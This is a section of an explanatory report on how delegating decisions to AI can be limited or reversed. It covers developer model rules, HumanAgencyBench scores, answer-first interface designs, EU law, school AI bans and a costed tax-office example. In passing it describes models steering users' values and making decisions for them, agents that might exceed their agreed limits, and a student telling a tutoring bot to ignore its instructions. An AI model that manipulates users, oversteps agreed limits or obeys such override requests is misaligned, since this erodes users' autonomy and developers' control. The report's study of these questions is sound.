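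## Can handing over decisions be limited or reversed?

Limits on what people hand over to AI have begun to appear. AI companies train their models to leave more of the thinking to users, some laws give people a right to a human decision, and some schools keep AI away from children while they learn. Any of these limits can fail if the person with the final say no longer knows enough to make the decision.

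### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document that Anthropic uses to train Claude, treats a person's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but if they have said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should take this into account. Claude may comfort a lonely user, but should show that it cares about the user having other sources of support.

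Anthropic also wants people to trust AI only as far as it is reliable. The company thinks people can depend on AI without checking every claim, as they do with a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if they have good reason to expect accuracy. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest that people are far from trusting AI this selectively, since those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers nearly as often as its right ones.

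Anthropic also addresses the fear that AI will replace soldiers and officials who could refuse a ruler's orders. It wants Claude to refuse in their place, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But the AI and whoever trains it would then hold the power to refuse. The document also covers only general-access models, and Anthropic has specialised models that do not fully fit it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar purpose and includes a promise not to let anyone use the company's models to undermine human autonomy. Before an AI agent starts a long task, it should agree with the user on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. An agent that books a business trip might get $4,000 and 24 hours. It may not go beyond the agreement, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warns against asking for approval too often, because users may start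 to approve everything out of habit, as Ruth's planning committee did.

Another rule forbids the models from tailoring political arguments to a person or group. If a father of two daughters asks a model to talk him out of voting for a candidate, it should give him general arguments rather than ones aimed at him. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring made less difference than training a model to persuade, so this rule restricts one of the weaker methods of persuasion. OpenAI published a broader principle in February 2025 that may matter more. Under it, models should avoid steering users to serve an agenda and should help them make their own best decisions.

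These documents describe what the companies want, but the models do not always do it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the rules or teach something the company didn't intend. OpenAI is adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

Both companies can also rewrite their rules whenever they like. Users can complain or move to a competitor, but they have no vote. A republican philosopher would therefore compare the rules to the promises of a kind master, who is free to break them.

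### How models behave in tests

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 AI models support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to shape the future deliberately through their actions. For each of six behaviours, one AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another model scored the 25 models' replies out of ten, deducting points for specified faults.

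| What the model should do | The user's message | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out a crucial detail | 24% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be, for example, a romantic partner | 33% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 34% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39% |
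| Correct misinformation | Contains one false claim among many true ones | 40% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts something odd, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money | 42% |

When users asked for a decision, the models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored about 60% on this test, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. Students who asked for guidance but not the answer usually got a full explanation that ended with the answer.

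Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for keeping social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Twelve of the older models hardly ever asked clarifying questions, while the four latest scored between 62% and 81% for asking them. Companies can evidently build these behaviours into a model, but the next model may not keep them.

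Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target, with good reason. Amira knew what she wanted from a job and lost nothing by asking an AI for a recommendation, but a model that gave her one could lose points. Anthropic's models scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25%, because they more often steered users back towards conventional benefits such as money. But a good friend might also speak up if someone turned down a better salary for the sake of a palindrome.

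The researchers also asked 468 people to mark some of the replies. They agreed with one another less than the AI marker agreed with their average mark. They may have rushed, or people may have different ideas of what supporting someone's agency involves.

Each test is a single message, so it can't show how a model treats someone who asks for a decision every day. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, and their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

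### Answering before the AI does

A well-designed screen can make people think for themselves even if the model would otherwise do the thinking for them. Margondai, Rader and colleagues propose in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) that doctors enter a provisional diagnosis before they see the AI's. The screen would then show where the two agree and differ. Doctors would practise on every case, and the hospital would have a record of their unaided judgement that could reveal a decline in their skill.

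Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested similar designs in 2021 with 199 people, who had to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the AI's answer and explanation immediately. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought the most, and such people already used the chatbot less in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

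The experiment measured mistakes within one session. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that any such design prevents people from losing skills over the years.

Another remedy is to make reviewers write down their reasons. The rule should apply whether they accept or reject the AI's advice, because if only rejections need reasons, accepting becomes the easy choice. A reviewer in a hurry can still ask a chatbot to write the reasons.

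Companies that sell to the public have little incentive to add this kind of effort. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, and a company that makes people work harder may lose them to one that doesn't. OpenAI says it intends to train its models to benefit users, not to increase revenue or keep users on the site when that does them no good. Outsiders would find it hard to check this.

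Hospitals and schools are more promising customers because they are partly harmed themselves if their staff or students stop thinking, and they can buy a design that the users dislike. OpenAI gives the example of a maths tutor that a developer has told to offer only hints. If a ninth-grader tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints, though the student can still open another chatbot.

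### The right to freedom of thought

International law protects thought more strictly than almost anything else. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, bars governments from restricting thought, even in a national emergency. Article 18 lets them restrict only how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety.

That absolute protection makes the right difficult to apply to persuasion. Courts usually weigh one right against another, such as a newspaper's freedom of speech against a politician's privacy. They can't do that with an absolute right, so they have to decide whether an influence violates it at all. If every attempt to change someone's mind violated the right, governments would have to ban sermons and election campaigns. But a right violated only by drugs and brainwashing wouldn't protect people from a chatbot that quietly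 shifts their opinions.

In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested criteria for telling acceptable from unacceptable influence, including whether the person consented, whether the influence was hidden, how unequal the two sides' power was, and whether it did harm. An AI that recommended a job to Ben because an employer had secretly paid for the recommendation would look bad on most of these, while a chatbot that openly argued for the same job would not.

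The treaty binds governments, so people need national laws to protect them from companies. It also does little for someone like Hana, since nobody has interfered with her thinking. She asks a chatbot how to vote because that is easier than reading a council budget.

### European rules on automated decisions

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if people then make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

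A chatbot that tricked a widow into handing over her savings would probably violate this ban. A writing assistant that moved a million people slightly towards one view of the death penalty might not, because significant harm would be hard to show. The ban protects people's ability to make their own decisions from serious abuse, but not from small influences that add up.

The Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

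This duty was due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The oversight duty comes close to describing a person with real power to decide, but the Act sets no minimum time for each case. A benefits office could appoint a trained official with full authority and give her 400 cases a day, leaving her just over a minute for each. Unless a court ruled that this was not effective oversight, claimants would get little more than her signature on the system's decision. Margondai and colleagues call this "compliance theater".

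Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. Paul's appeals office, where the system that refused his move also answers his letters, would probably not satisfy this rule.

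Courts have made it harder for companies to get around Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" so that the computer no longer decides alone. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. People still have to know about their right under Article 22 and have the time to use it.

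EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. It covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. A human, rather than software, must now make any decision to suspend or dismiss them. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks.

The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee the software the authority to override it, and bars platforms from dismissing or punishing them for doing so. A supervisor who excuses a rider with a sick child therefore has less reason to fear headquarters. This brings people closer to a real power to decide than the other rules do, but only for some decisions. Software can still set fares and assign orders, and the directive doesn't cover ordinary warehouse workers.

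### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

These rules take a choice away from children so that they will be better able to choose as adults. They are easier to defend than similar rules for adults, and they fit the evidence that students who let AI do their practice for them learn less.

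A school can enforce such a ban in the classroom but not at home. The ALEKS records suggest that students use AI more when nobody is watching, so schools may have to move more practice into lessons. A complete ban also rules out good teaching with AI, such as the lessons in Sierra Leone that raised maths scores. New York's approach lets students start using AI in high school, after some years of learning without it. The restrictions are too new for anyone to know whether they improve learning.

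### What it takes to take a decision back

In August 2020 the British government took a decision back from an algorithm in four days. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades, which help decide university places. The model lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. After protests, ministers let students have their teachers' grades where those were higher.

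Ministers had the authority to withdraw the model, and the resulting problems, mainly inflated grades and overfull university courses, were tolerable. But they could act so quickly because teachers knew how to assess their students and had already submitted grades for them. If schools had relied on the model for ten years and teachers had stopped assessing students, ministers could still have withdrawn it but would have had nothing to replace it with.

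A company that has automated a job can also go back to hiring people for it, if enough people still have the skills. The payments company Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again in 2025, after its chief executive conceded that its reliance on AI had lowered quality. Finding those people would have been much harder if every company had automated customer service a generation earlier.

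Some skills last better than others when people rely on automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less automation than usual. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. An organisation that tests only whether its staff can still carry out a task may therefore miss a loss of judgement.

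People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but Margondai and colleagues point out that an emergency may not leave time to relearn it. They also predict that people keep most of a skill until they have delegated a certain amount, and then lose it quickly. Nobody has tested this prediction. If it is true, staff could do well in several annual tests and then suddenly fail one.

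An invented example shows how the conditions fit together. For eight years, a tax office has let an AI system choose which businesses to audit. The office now suspects the system unfairly singles out small shops and wants its officials to make the choice again. Each year 40,000 tax returns need a closer look. One trained official can examine 2,000 a year, so the office needs 20 officials, but only six of its staff have ever done the work.

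Training takes a year, and each experienced official can train two others while doing half the usual work. If six were left, the office would have 18 trained officials after one year and all 20 after two. If only one were left, it would have three after one year, nine after two and 20 after three. If none were left, the office would have to borrow officials from another country or start from old manuals.

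The office also needs a stopgap for the first year, when the six officials would be busy training others and could examine only 6,000 returns. For the other 34,000, the office could choose audits at random or use a few written rules, such as auditing any café that reports less income than it pays in rent. It could start doing this the next morning, though it would catch fewer cheats than with the AI.

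The head of the office may lack the authority to switch. The contract might run for another five years, or the supplier might hold the only usable copy of the audit records. Before signing, the office could have avoided both problems by insisting on a right to leave and its own copy of the records.

Even if the office has the authority to go back to human choice, it has to be able to afford the change. Suppose the AI costs $200,000 a year and 20 officials together cost $1.6 million. If audits bring in $50 million a year when the AI chooses them and $45 million when people do, going back would cost $6.4 million a year. A finance minister might pay that to stop unfair treatment of shopkeepers, but would probably not pay it just on the principle that officials ought to decide.

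The office would have found it cheaper never to hand over all the work. Keeping its six officials choosing audits from 12,000 returns a year would have cost about $2 million a year, made up of $480,000 in pay and about $1.5 million in lost tax, and the office would always have had people who could train others. If it had divided the returns at random between the officials and the AI, it could also have compared their choices, and might have noticed the bias against small shops years earlier.

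The office may not need to take back every choice. A few officials could decide that small shops should face fewer audits, have the supplier change the system, and check a sample of the results. The AI would still choose whom to audit, while people decided what the audits are for. The officials would still need to know enough about auditing to tell whether the change had worked.

By then the staff may not want the decision back. Margondai and colleagues call it "preference inversion" when people prefer to delegate a task, can no longer do it themselves and deny having lost anything. The researchers see a problem only when all three are true, because someone who can still do the work, or who knows what they have given up, may have good reasons to delegate. The tax office could find out which applies to its staff by switching the system off for one week a year and checking how well they choose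 without it.
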